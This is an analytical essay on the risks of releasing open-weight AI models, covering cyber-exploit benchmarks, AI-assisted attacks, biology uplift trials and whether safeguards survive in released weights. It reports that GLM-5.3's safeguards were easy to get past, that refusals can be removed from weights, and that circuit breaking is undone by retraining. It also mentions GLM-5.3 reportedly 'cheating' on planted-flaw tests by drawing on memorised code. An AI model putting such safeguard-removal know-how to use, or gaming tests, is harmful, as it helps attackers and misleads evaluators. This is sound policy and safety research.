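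Anthropic has used its models to search for flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 2 November the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects. As far as Anthropic knows, the maintainers had fixed 629 of these, or about one in eight (Anthropic's dashboard, 2026).

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, gives a lower figure of 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in September. The ledger is probably out of date, since Anthropic updates it in occasional batches. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) noted that the dashboard showed 421 fixes in early September, so by the dashboard's count maintainers fixed 208 more in about eight weeks.

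Even at the higher rate of 26 fixes a week, maintainers would need more than three years to deal with the other reports they had already received. This backlog overstates the danger, because some reports are wrong and others are minor. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity. Outsiders also can't check most of the findings. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to this in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), writing that Anthropic "just says 'trust us'".

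Most of the delay is the time people need to confirm each flaw, write a fix and check that the fix breaks nothing else, which averages two weeks for a serious flaw. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that own their code move much faster. In three weeks, business customers used a publicly available Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Early access has therefore helped organisations with paid security staff far more than the volunteers whose code many of them rely on.

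It's harder to tell how many attacks the project prevented. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or the fixes may have come in time.

### Hospitals, power stations and vaccines

A fix only protects people once they install it. Under the software industry's usual rules, whoever finds a flaw publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner. A flaw found on 7 April and fixed just before the deadline could stay private until about 20 August, roughly a week before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Anthropic plans to shorten the period to 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That will push maintainers to work faster but also expose users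 whose software has no fix yet.

A large web company can install an update within hours. A hospital may have to wait for a scanner's manufacturer to approve it, and a power station may have to wait for its next planned shutdown. If shutdowns come once a year, the average wait is six months, which is longer than the buffer.

An organisation that needs 200 days to close a flaw is exposed for 57 days if the buffer lasts 143. A rule that delayed open releases by another 90 days would eliminate that exposure. An organisation that needs 400 days would still be exposed for 167, and one that never updates its systems would gain nothing. So a delay of a few months is worth most to organisations that are already working on fixes but need slightly longer to finish. The others need protection that doesn't depend on updates. Anthropic recommends requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping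 thorough logs, and a hospital can do both within months. It can also rehearse working without its computers.

Vaccines are slower still. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was a record, and nobody can design a vaccine for a pathogen that doesn't exist yet. Toner's suggestions for biology are therefore general: screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling masks, developing drugs that work against many viruses, and building factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. Screening could begin within a buffer of months, but the drugs and factories would take years. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

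She doesn't claim that the strategy will work. Several dangers could arrive at once, or someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking, leaving no time to prepare. She also doesn't think it would help against AI systems that escape human control, because societies have no experience of adapting to that. Someone who accepts her argument about costs could still want a longer delay for biological abilities than for hacking.

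### Whether a pause shortens the buffer

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Two months earlier, Amodei had proposed slowing the whole field, a plan Leavy (2026) criticized in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. If open developers keep working while closed ones pause, defenders might get less time to prepare.

A pause in training can't shorten the buffer for abilities that closed models already have, because that buffer has already started. The pause might even lengthen it slightly, since followers would have no newer model to distil.

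A pause affects new abilities differently. Suppose a closed developer would have reached one on 1 March and an open developer on 22 July, leaving a buffer of 143 days. A six-week pause moves the first date to 12 April. If the open developer works independently, the buffer shrinks to 101 days. If it depends entirely on copying, both dates move and the buffer stays the same. The open model arrives no earlier than 22 July in either case. Defenders lose up to six weeks of using the new model before attackers have it, which would hurt a project like Glasswing but not a hospital that is replacing its old computers.

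The real effect of Anthropic's pause is probably much smaller, because the company continued its research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which is probably slightly too low. Another American company might also reach the new ability first, in which case Anthropic's pause wouldn't change when the buffer starts.

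A longer pause could put more of the American lead at risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of serious failures, if developers used it to make their models safer. But in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so they could lose their whole lead if they paused alone for a year. Amodei therefore wants governments to coordinate the slowdown and seek China's cooperation. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would make an agreement with China even more necessary.

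Withholding a finished model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, gives defenders more time than pausing training would, as long as nobody steals the model, because vetted defenders can start working with it immediately.

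## What open models have added to cyberattacks

A head start for defenders is worth having only if attackers do more damage once they get a similar model. GLM-5.3 is the best case for checking this. Its developer, two government institutes, a security company and one of its main competitors have all measured how well it can hack, and criminals have been able to download it since late August 2026. The measurements agree fairly well, but there is much less evidence about what people have done with the model.

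### Two weeks in August

Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after announcing the model on 14 August. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay. Concordia had worked with Z.AI on its risk framework, so it isn't independent of the company.

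Z.AI said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the refusal training was certain to be included in the published weights, and Axios reports that Z.AI acknowledged it couldn't control how people would modify or use the model. Security partners had early access for about as long as a maintainer needs to fix one serious flaw.

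Z.AI writes in *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during post-training. The company must have expected some improvement, since Axios reports that it had the model practise cyber tasks to make it better at finding flaws. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its improvement over GLM-5.2 came from post-training. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, and anyone with enough chips and expertise could have tried similar training on them. Withholding GLM-5.3 would have slowed such people down, but they would still have had GLM-5.2's weights to start from.

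The published file lists 753 billion weights. This is close to GLM-5.2's 744 billion but more than twice the 320 billion given in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 4 bits each, the weights take up about 377 GB, and even at 2 bits they would not fit on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. If the densing law held for hacking, a model of similar ability would fit on a gaming card between November 2027 and February 2028, several months later than an estimate based on 320 billion weights.

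On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that the model could build complete attacks on its own and that its safeguards were easy to get past. The paper concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though defenders could benefit too. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and gains if customers distrust open models. But a CAISI assessment published on 17 September supports Anthropic's findings on capability. It found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

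Both assessments came out after the weights did, though governments can work faster than that. The British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before its own deadline for releasing the weights. They ran only a few tests, but a two-week delay between launch and release is long enough for a rough independent result.

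### From a known flaw to a working attack

An attacker who finds a flaw in a program still needs an exploit, which is code that turns the flaw into an attack. Writing one for a modern browser is specialist work. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, tests this skill in models on 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model starts with a known flaw and earns credit for each milestone on the way to an attack. An early milestone is making the program crash, and the last is running any code the attacker chooses, which lets the attacker take over the target.

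Published results use two different scores. One is the average share of milestones a model reaches, and the other counts only complete exploits.

| Model | Average share of milestones | Complete exploits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 (open, June 2026) | 24% | |
| Kimi K3 (open, July 2026) | 32% | None on 41 flaws |
| GLM-5.3 (open, August 2026) | 54% | 50 in 410 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed, April 2026) | | 56 in 410 attempts |
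| Claude Mythos 5 (closed) | 78% | |

Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3*, an article about Anthropic's warning, that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7%, with 410 attempts each. Chance could easily produce a difference of six successes, so the two models are about equal on this test.

In May, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had produced complete exploits for 21 of the 41 flaws, counting a success in either of two versions of the test. Only one other model had produced any, and it produced two with the help of special software. By the end of August, a model that could produce complete exploits was free to download.

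Anthropic had a newer model by then. Baptista and Chen report Z.AI's own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a version of Claude Fable 5 without cybersecurity safeguards that only vetted organisations can use. In a test of 869 tasks, GLM-5.3 built 130 working attacks in six hours and Mythos 5 built 247. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher, with 84.5% against 83.8%. GLM-5.2 had already scored 77.2% on CyberGym, so most of GLM-5.3's improvement was in exploiting flaws rather than finding them. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found this in October, when it measured GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits at more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

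Kimi K3 shows how uneven these skills can be. In the joint British and American test, it completed none of the 41 exploits, while the best closed models completed about 20 on average. But it did much better at attacking The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines that takes 32 steps to take over and would occupy an expert for roughly 20 hours. UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten attempts. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten, and Moonshot planned to release its weights less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

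By July the best closed models were completing the network attack in six or seven attempts out of ten, but a criminal who doesn't care which company gets hit can accept a lower success rate. At a success rate of one in ten, an attacker who tried ten similar networks would have a 65% chance of taking over at least one. Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated one, which gives the model a way in at the start, has a route to the end deliberately built in, and has no staff or software trying to stop an intruder.

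The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen attack scenarios, based on real incidents, that require a model to choose a route and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once and refused none, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). This was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

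Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed, the model had drawn on its memory of the program's code. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted change by comparison, but a criminal looking for an undiscovered flaw has no clean original to compare with. Such tests therefore probably overstate how good a model is at finding new flaws. Closed models also draw on memory in this way, so the problem affects the absolute scores more than the gap between open and closed models.

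### Four months or seven

AISI used two kinds of test to estimate that open models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capability. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives less weight to the seven-month figure because it has few simulated networks to test on. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

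| Tester | Open model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall cyber ability | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, overall cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | The frontier in early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | Just under 5 months |

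All of these are shorter than most of AISI's estimates for 2025, which ran from 6 to 10 months. But they don't show that the lag is still shrinking, because Epoch AI's figure, from October, is no shorter than AISI's from the summer. Subtracting Epoch AI's figure from GLM-5.3's release date puts the model level with closed models from before Mythos Preview, whereas the exploit counts put it level with Mythos Preview itself. Both can be right, because Z.AI may have caught up in building exploits while remaining further behind across the whole range of hacking skills.

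Another estimate comes from the research group Lyptus, which measures models by how long the tasks they can handle would take a human. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this time has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models trail closed ones by the same period. An open model can therefore handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can.

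How long an attacker lets the model work matters at least as much. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens, the length of the tasks it could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At Lyptus's rate of progress, models would take about ten months to improve that much. Nobody has shown that open models benefit as much from extra tokens, but if they do, an attacker who lets an open model work for longer could do better than one who runs the best closed model briefly.

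Long hacking attempts also cost less with an open model. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but on short tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, it cost 28 cents per task and Opus cost $12.50. When GLM-5.2 came out, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported that security researchers were worried mainly that advanced hacking skills were becoming much cheaper and easier to get.

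### A thousand dollars for an exploit

In October, Epoch AI found that security fixes can help attackers. Open-source projects such as Firefox develop their code in public, so a fix can be public before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each, as much as ten hours of work by a human specialist charging $100 an hour, and needed only one click from the victim.

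Defenders who use AI to find more flaws also publish more fixes, and each fix gives attackers a hint they can use against users who haven't installed it. This weakens the common argument that AI will make software safer by helping defenders find flaws. For example, the fixes Mozilla made to Firefox with Mythos's help make users safer once they install the update. Until then, users are safer only if attackers didn't know about the flaws and can't work them out from the fixes.

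Mozilla can shorten this period by sending out updates sooner, or avoid it by keeping security fixes private until the update is ready, though this would make its code somewhat less open to outside checking. Neither remedy requires restricting open models. A closed model with similar skills could presumably build the same exploits, but its provider would have a chance of noticing the misuse.

### What attackers have done so far

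None of these tests shows that anyone has been harmed because Z.AI published GLM-5.3. Nathan Lambert made this point on 6 October in *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. More than a month after the release, he found little public evidence of serious attacks, and no attack that anyone had attributed to the model. According to Blanco's summary of the essay, Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

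It does weaken the most alarming predictions. If one download enabled amateurs to shut down hospitals, signs would probably have appeared within a month. It is weaker evidence against a gradual rise, because criminals need time to change their methods and victims may not discover a break-in for weeks.

Anthropic could describe an early espionage campaign because the attackers used Claude through its service, but Z.AI can't see what people do with GLM-5.3 on their own servers. We would therefore see few attributed attacks whether criminals were ignoring the model or using it carefully.

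The security researcher Joshua Saxe predicted a gradual change in cybercrime in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, written before GLM-5.3 existed. He argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy. He expects the main change to come from agents that help at many stages of a crime, with one person managing several of them and checking on them occasionally. That would lead to more attacks of familiar kinds, and a model could contribute without being able to write a browser exploit.

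Later reports fit this prediction better than they fit the fear of entirely new attacks. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to AI models. It found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

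This is fairly firm evidence that attackers use open models, since a government agency with access to incident reports names them as one of the tools. It doesn't show how much of the rise open models caused, because the attackers had another source of AI. The rise began within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, which suggests that the model contributed, but Kimi K3 had come out a month earlier, and the software that directs such agents was improving too.

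The FBI's warning of 5 December is weaker evidence about open models, although the targets were more serious. According to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026), AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, but "AI-enabled" covers closed models as well. Closed OpenAI models carried out the year's most thoroughly investigated AI break-in, at Hugging Face, so we can't assume that a serious AI attack involved open models.

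In August, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Dream reported the attack before Z.AI released GLM-5.3's weights, so it isn't evidence of that release's effects. An open-source agent can also run on a closed model, because "open-source" may describe only the software that gives the model its tools and instructions.

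Lambert's observation was therefore fair when he made it, but it is less reassuring now because attacks have increased and some of the attackers use open models. We still don't know how many of those attacks would have failed without open models.

### Who can patch, and how fast

Defenders can download the same weights. Z.AI calls GLM-5.3 an "open shield" and offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It says its models have found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) describes 1,097 of these as medium to high severity, while Axios describes more than 1,000 as high or critical. The difference matters to maintainers who already have thousands of reports from Project Glasswing and need to know which to read first.

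Open models have a clearer advantage during an attack, when defenders can't wait for a company to approve them. Hugging Face found this in July, when it turned to GLM-5.2. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who criticizes the open release of dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated and replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

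They are describing different defenders. Delangue has in mind cases like Firefox, where one fix from Mozilla protects everyone who installs the update. But each hospital has to look after its own mix of equipment and software, and a good investigation at Hugging Face doesn't change that. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because its staff knew what to ask and had the hardware to run it.

Suppose attackers once needed 14 days to turn a published fix into an attack, and now need one. A browser user who gets the update after 10 days used to be safe and is now exposed for 9 days. A hospital that takes 200 days to update used to be exposed for 186 days and is now exposed for 199, an increase of only 7%. Faster exploits make the greatest difference to people whose updates used to arrive just in time, and the makers of their software are best able to deliver updates faster.

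The hospital's bigger problem is the number of attackers. It was already exposed for most of the year, and may have escaped because too few skilled criminals had time to attack it. If cheap agents let each criminal try ten times as many targets, someone is likely to break in, even with no better exploits. Publishing a better model for defenders won't help much unless someone also pays for staff and newer equipment.

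On present evidence, the makers of widely used software can probably keep up with attackers, because they can run the same models and fix a flaw once for everybody. Organisations that are slow to install fixes are worse off. The National Cyber Security Centre found that good practice would have stopped nearly all the recent attacks. This is encouraging for these organisations, but it also means that many victims had not taken precautions that were available before any of these models came out.

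### What would settle the marginal risk

The effect of open release on cyberattacks is the number of attacks that would not have happened without it, minus the number it helped prevent. Counting the attacks that involved an open model is therefore not enough to measure it. Suppose there are 100 more attacks a month than before, and 60 of them involve open models. If 40 of those 60 would have happened anyway, because the attackers would have bought resold access to a closed model, open release added 20. If defenders also used open models to prevent 30 attacks a month, open release reduced attacks by 10 overall. These numbers are invented, and nobody yet has good estimates of the real ones.

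The same problem applies to a single release, because without GLM-5.3 attackers would still have had GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.3 added the most for browser exploits, where Kimi K3 had completed none, and probably little for routine break-ins that weaker models can already help with. The National Cyber Security Centre's description suggests that routine methods account for most of the recent rise. If so, blocking GLM-5.3 alone would have prevented fewer attacks than one would expect from its test scores.

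Investigators could narrow the uncertainty by reporting which model they find when they seize an attacker's server. Researchers could also run a controlled trial in which people of similar skill attack the same simulated network, some with GLM-5.3 and others with an older open model, a closed model with its safeguards on, or ordinary tools. The network would need active defenders, which current simulations lack. The trial would measure how much the model helps an attacker, but not how many people want to use it.

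Another useful measure would be the time between the publication of a fix and the first attack on the flaw it repairs. If GLM-5.3 has changed what criminals do, that time should have shortened since August, and more so for software whose fixes appear in public before the update than for software whose makers keep fixes private. Closed models improved over the same months, so a shorter time alone wouldn't show which kind of model was responsible.

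Developers of closed models could help separate the two by publishing the dates when they shut down large groups of resold accounts. If attacks fell after each shutdown and stayed down, that would suggest attackers depend on closed models and that open ones are a poor substitute. If attacks recovered within days without new resold accounts, attackers would most likely have switched to open models, which nobody can shut off.

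## Biological weapons, and whether safeguards can last in released weights

Many people who would accept somewhat more cybercrime in return for open models treat biology as a separate question. A company can recover from a cyberattack, and its staff usually learn something that makes the next one harder, but the first engineered pandemic could kill millions of people.

In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, Amodei worried that attackers would have a strong advantage in biology, because a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. But besides information, an attacker has to obtain equipment and materials and do delicate work by hand, which a model on a laptop can't do for them.

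Biological attacks are too rare to track month by month. The closest thing to field evidence came in September 2026, when Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). There were five cases, and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that no law required Anthropic to act. Research that could support a weapon can also have a peaceful purpose, so the cases don't prove that anyone was building one. But Anthropic would not have seen any of them if the scientists had used a downloaded model.

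### What novices managed in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether models help beginners with this kind of laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory, working alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus, and nobody told participants which methods or supplies to use.

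Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but no language models. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models |
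| --- | --- | --- |
| All three tasks, as the researchers expected | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All three tasks, as outside forecasters expected | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| All three tasks, actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Growing cells, actual result | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The models made no detectable difference to the main result. They may have helped with growing cells, where the group with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates for that task could be due to chance (P = 0.059), but among people who attended nearly every session it was larger (79.7% with models, 62.5% without) and less easily explained by chance (P = 0.025).

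Nine finishers are too few to rule out a real effect. Even if models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few successes would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five tasks, in an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. The internet group's success rate was 6.6%, so that range implies a rate of about 4.5% to 15.5% with models.

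Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models reached the step than of the group without them. Models from mid-2025 evidently didn't turn beginners into competent virologists in two months, but they may have helped a little, which matters if enough people try.

The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't ask anyone to combine the steps into a single project. Other conditions made the work harder than it would be for a determined attacker. Participants had only eight weeks and four hours of training in using models, and they couldn't study at home. Two in five of those with models never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of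 the worst case.

### Good answers and bad advice

Novices with models do much better than novices without them on biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience eight sets of difficult questions and computer-based tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. People with models were 4.16 times more accurate than people with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models also beat experts working without them.

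The comparison with experts is rough, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. A few participants also found some of the questions online. Still, the effect is large, and the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so people with more practice might get more out of the same models. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. Many of these models were closed, so closed services in 2025 weren't reliable barriers either.

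The usual explanation for the gap between the two studies is tacit knowledge, the know-how people get from practice and find hard to put into words. Hong and colleagues found some support for this, since both of their groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and a video can show how to handle a flask better than text can.

But the models' advice was often wrong too. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report on an analysis of the participants' conversations, done by the think tank RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method of joining them, while a 2026 model got both right. If bad advice caused much of the failure, the trial is weaker evidence about current models than it seems. Someone would have to repeat it with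 newer models to find out how much weaker.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, which makes inexperience a weak defence. This is a judgment based on about 60 years of combined laboratory work, not a measurement. The trial partly supports it. Of the participants without models, more than half learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult, but only one in fifteen completed all three central tasks.

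Trained biologists could be a greater concern than beginners, because they already have the practical skills and can spot bad advice. Anthropic's five cases involved scientists, but there seems to be no public laboratory trial of how much models help people like them.

An attacker also needs materials, and governments can make these harder to obtain without restricting any model. For example, they can have orders for synthetic DNA screened, as Toner recommends and as Özcan and colleagues also recommend.

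### What a downloader can get

People can now run models such as GLM-5.2 without supervision. GLM-5.2 roughly matches GPT-5.2, which came out after the laboratory trial ended, so someone who downloads it probably has a better general model than the trial's participants did, though its biological advice may not be better.

In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored only willingness and detail, so a long, confident, wrong answer would count against a model as much as a correct one. The American models also had an advantage because CAISI tested them with their providers' filters on, while GLM-5.2 ran on CAISI's own servers with only the refusals Z.ai had trained into it. The comparison reflects the difference users would encounter,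 but it doesn't isolate how cautious the models themselves are.

The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking, according to The Next Web. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in either subject. CAISI found that it refused some biological questions, but CAISI and SaferAI asked different things. SaferAI's biology tasks were dual-use, meaning they had both peaceful and harmful applications, and a model that refused all such requests would be of little use to a medical researcher.

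Both organisations tested the model as Z.AI released it. OpenAI had gone further with gpt-oss, in the study that led it to publish the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to become as good as possible at biology and hacking. They were simulating an attacker who has technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who can't train such a model from scratch.

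OpenAI's researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1. The altered model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

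Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology. Their comparison with other open models probably overstates the addition, because they didn't train those models in the same way. But they may have underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss could become, since they had limited training data and a skilled attacker might find something they missed. OpenAI was also judging its own product. Even so, testing a model after trying hard to make it dangerous is a much better basis for a release decision than counting how often the original model refuses.

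The conclusion also may not last. Wallace and colleagues share Bengio and colleagues' concern about many small steps adding up, and think even small open models may eventually reach the High level.

### Leaving dangerous text out of training

People can remove trained refusals from downloaded weights, and Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared. Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place, so for a safeguard to last, the developer has to keep the model from having the knowledge or make it hard to restore.

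The most direct way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model is to remove it from the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without biology that might be relevant to weapons. A program searched every document for listed technical terms. In the strict version, they discarded every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. In a gentler version, a small model reviewed the flagged documents during the last phase of training and kept those it classed as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

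When the filtered models judged possible answers one at a time, they did no better than chance on questions about the removed subjects. They did as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach them the missing material with about 300 million tokens of scientific text. The filtered models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

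Filtering probably works because, as Li's tests suggested, a model has to store obscure facts in its weights, and it can't store facts that weren't in its training data.

The protection is still limited. The retraining took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, so an attacker who could afford that could probably afford more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The documents they used and the matching test questions cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. But they acknowledge nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

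Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the summary of a particular paper. When they included the summary, the filtered models did well. A model with web search could look up the missing facts itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is a good answer for a single fact, but a weaker one if the person needs help understanding a dozen papers and how they fit together.

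How much the filtering reduces a model's usefulness depends on the user. A hospital that uses the model to write up medical notes might not notice the change, while a laboratory developing vaccines would lose some of the knowledge it needs. Good scores on tests outside biology don't measure that loss.

It's also uncertain how well the results apply to larger models. O'Brien and colleagues used small research models that were weaker than others of their size, and tested them mainly with multiple-choice questions. A much more capable model might infer some of what its developer had removed. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biological sources when it trained gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. This doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues, because OpenAI reduced the text rather than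 removing it, but it suggests that partial filtering has little effect.

### Making a finished model harder to retrain

A developer would have to retrain a finished model from scratch to filter its training text, but can instead give it further training meant to make it resist tampering. In one method, called circuit breaking, the developer trains the model so that questions about a dangerous subject disrupt its internal processing, while other questions leave it unaffected. Other methods simulate attacks during training and teach the model to withstand them.

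Circuit breaking protects fairly well against cleverly worded requests. It also helps where filtering fails. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, models with this training did badly on biological questions even when the prompt contained the answer. The training had only a minor effect on the models' general abilities, but a model that can't use a biology paper is less useful to biologists with good reasons for reading it.

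The main weakness of these methods is retraining, which they are supposed to prevent. O'Brien and colleagues write that several hundred retraining steps or fewer can consistently undo existing techniques. In their tests, circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when they retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. A company that retrained such a model on its own documents could therefore remove the protection by accident.

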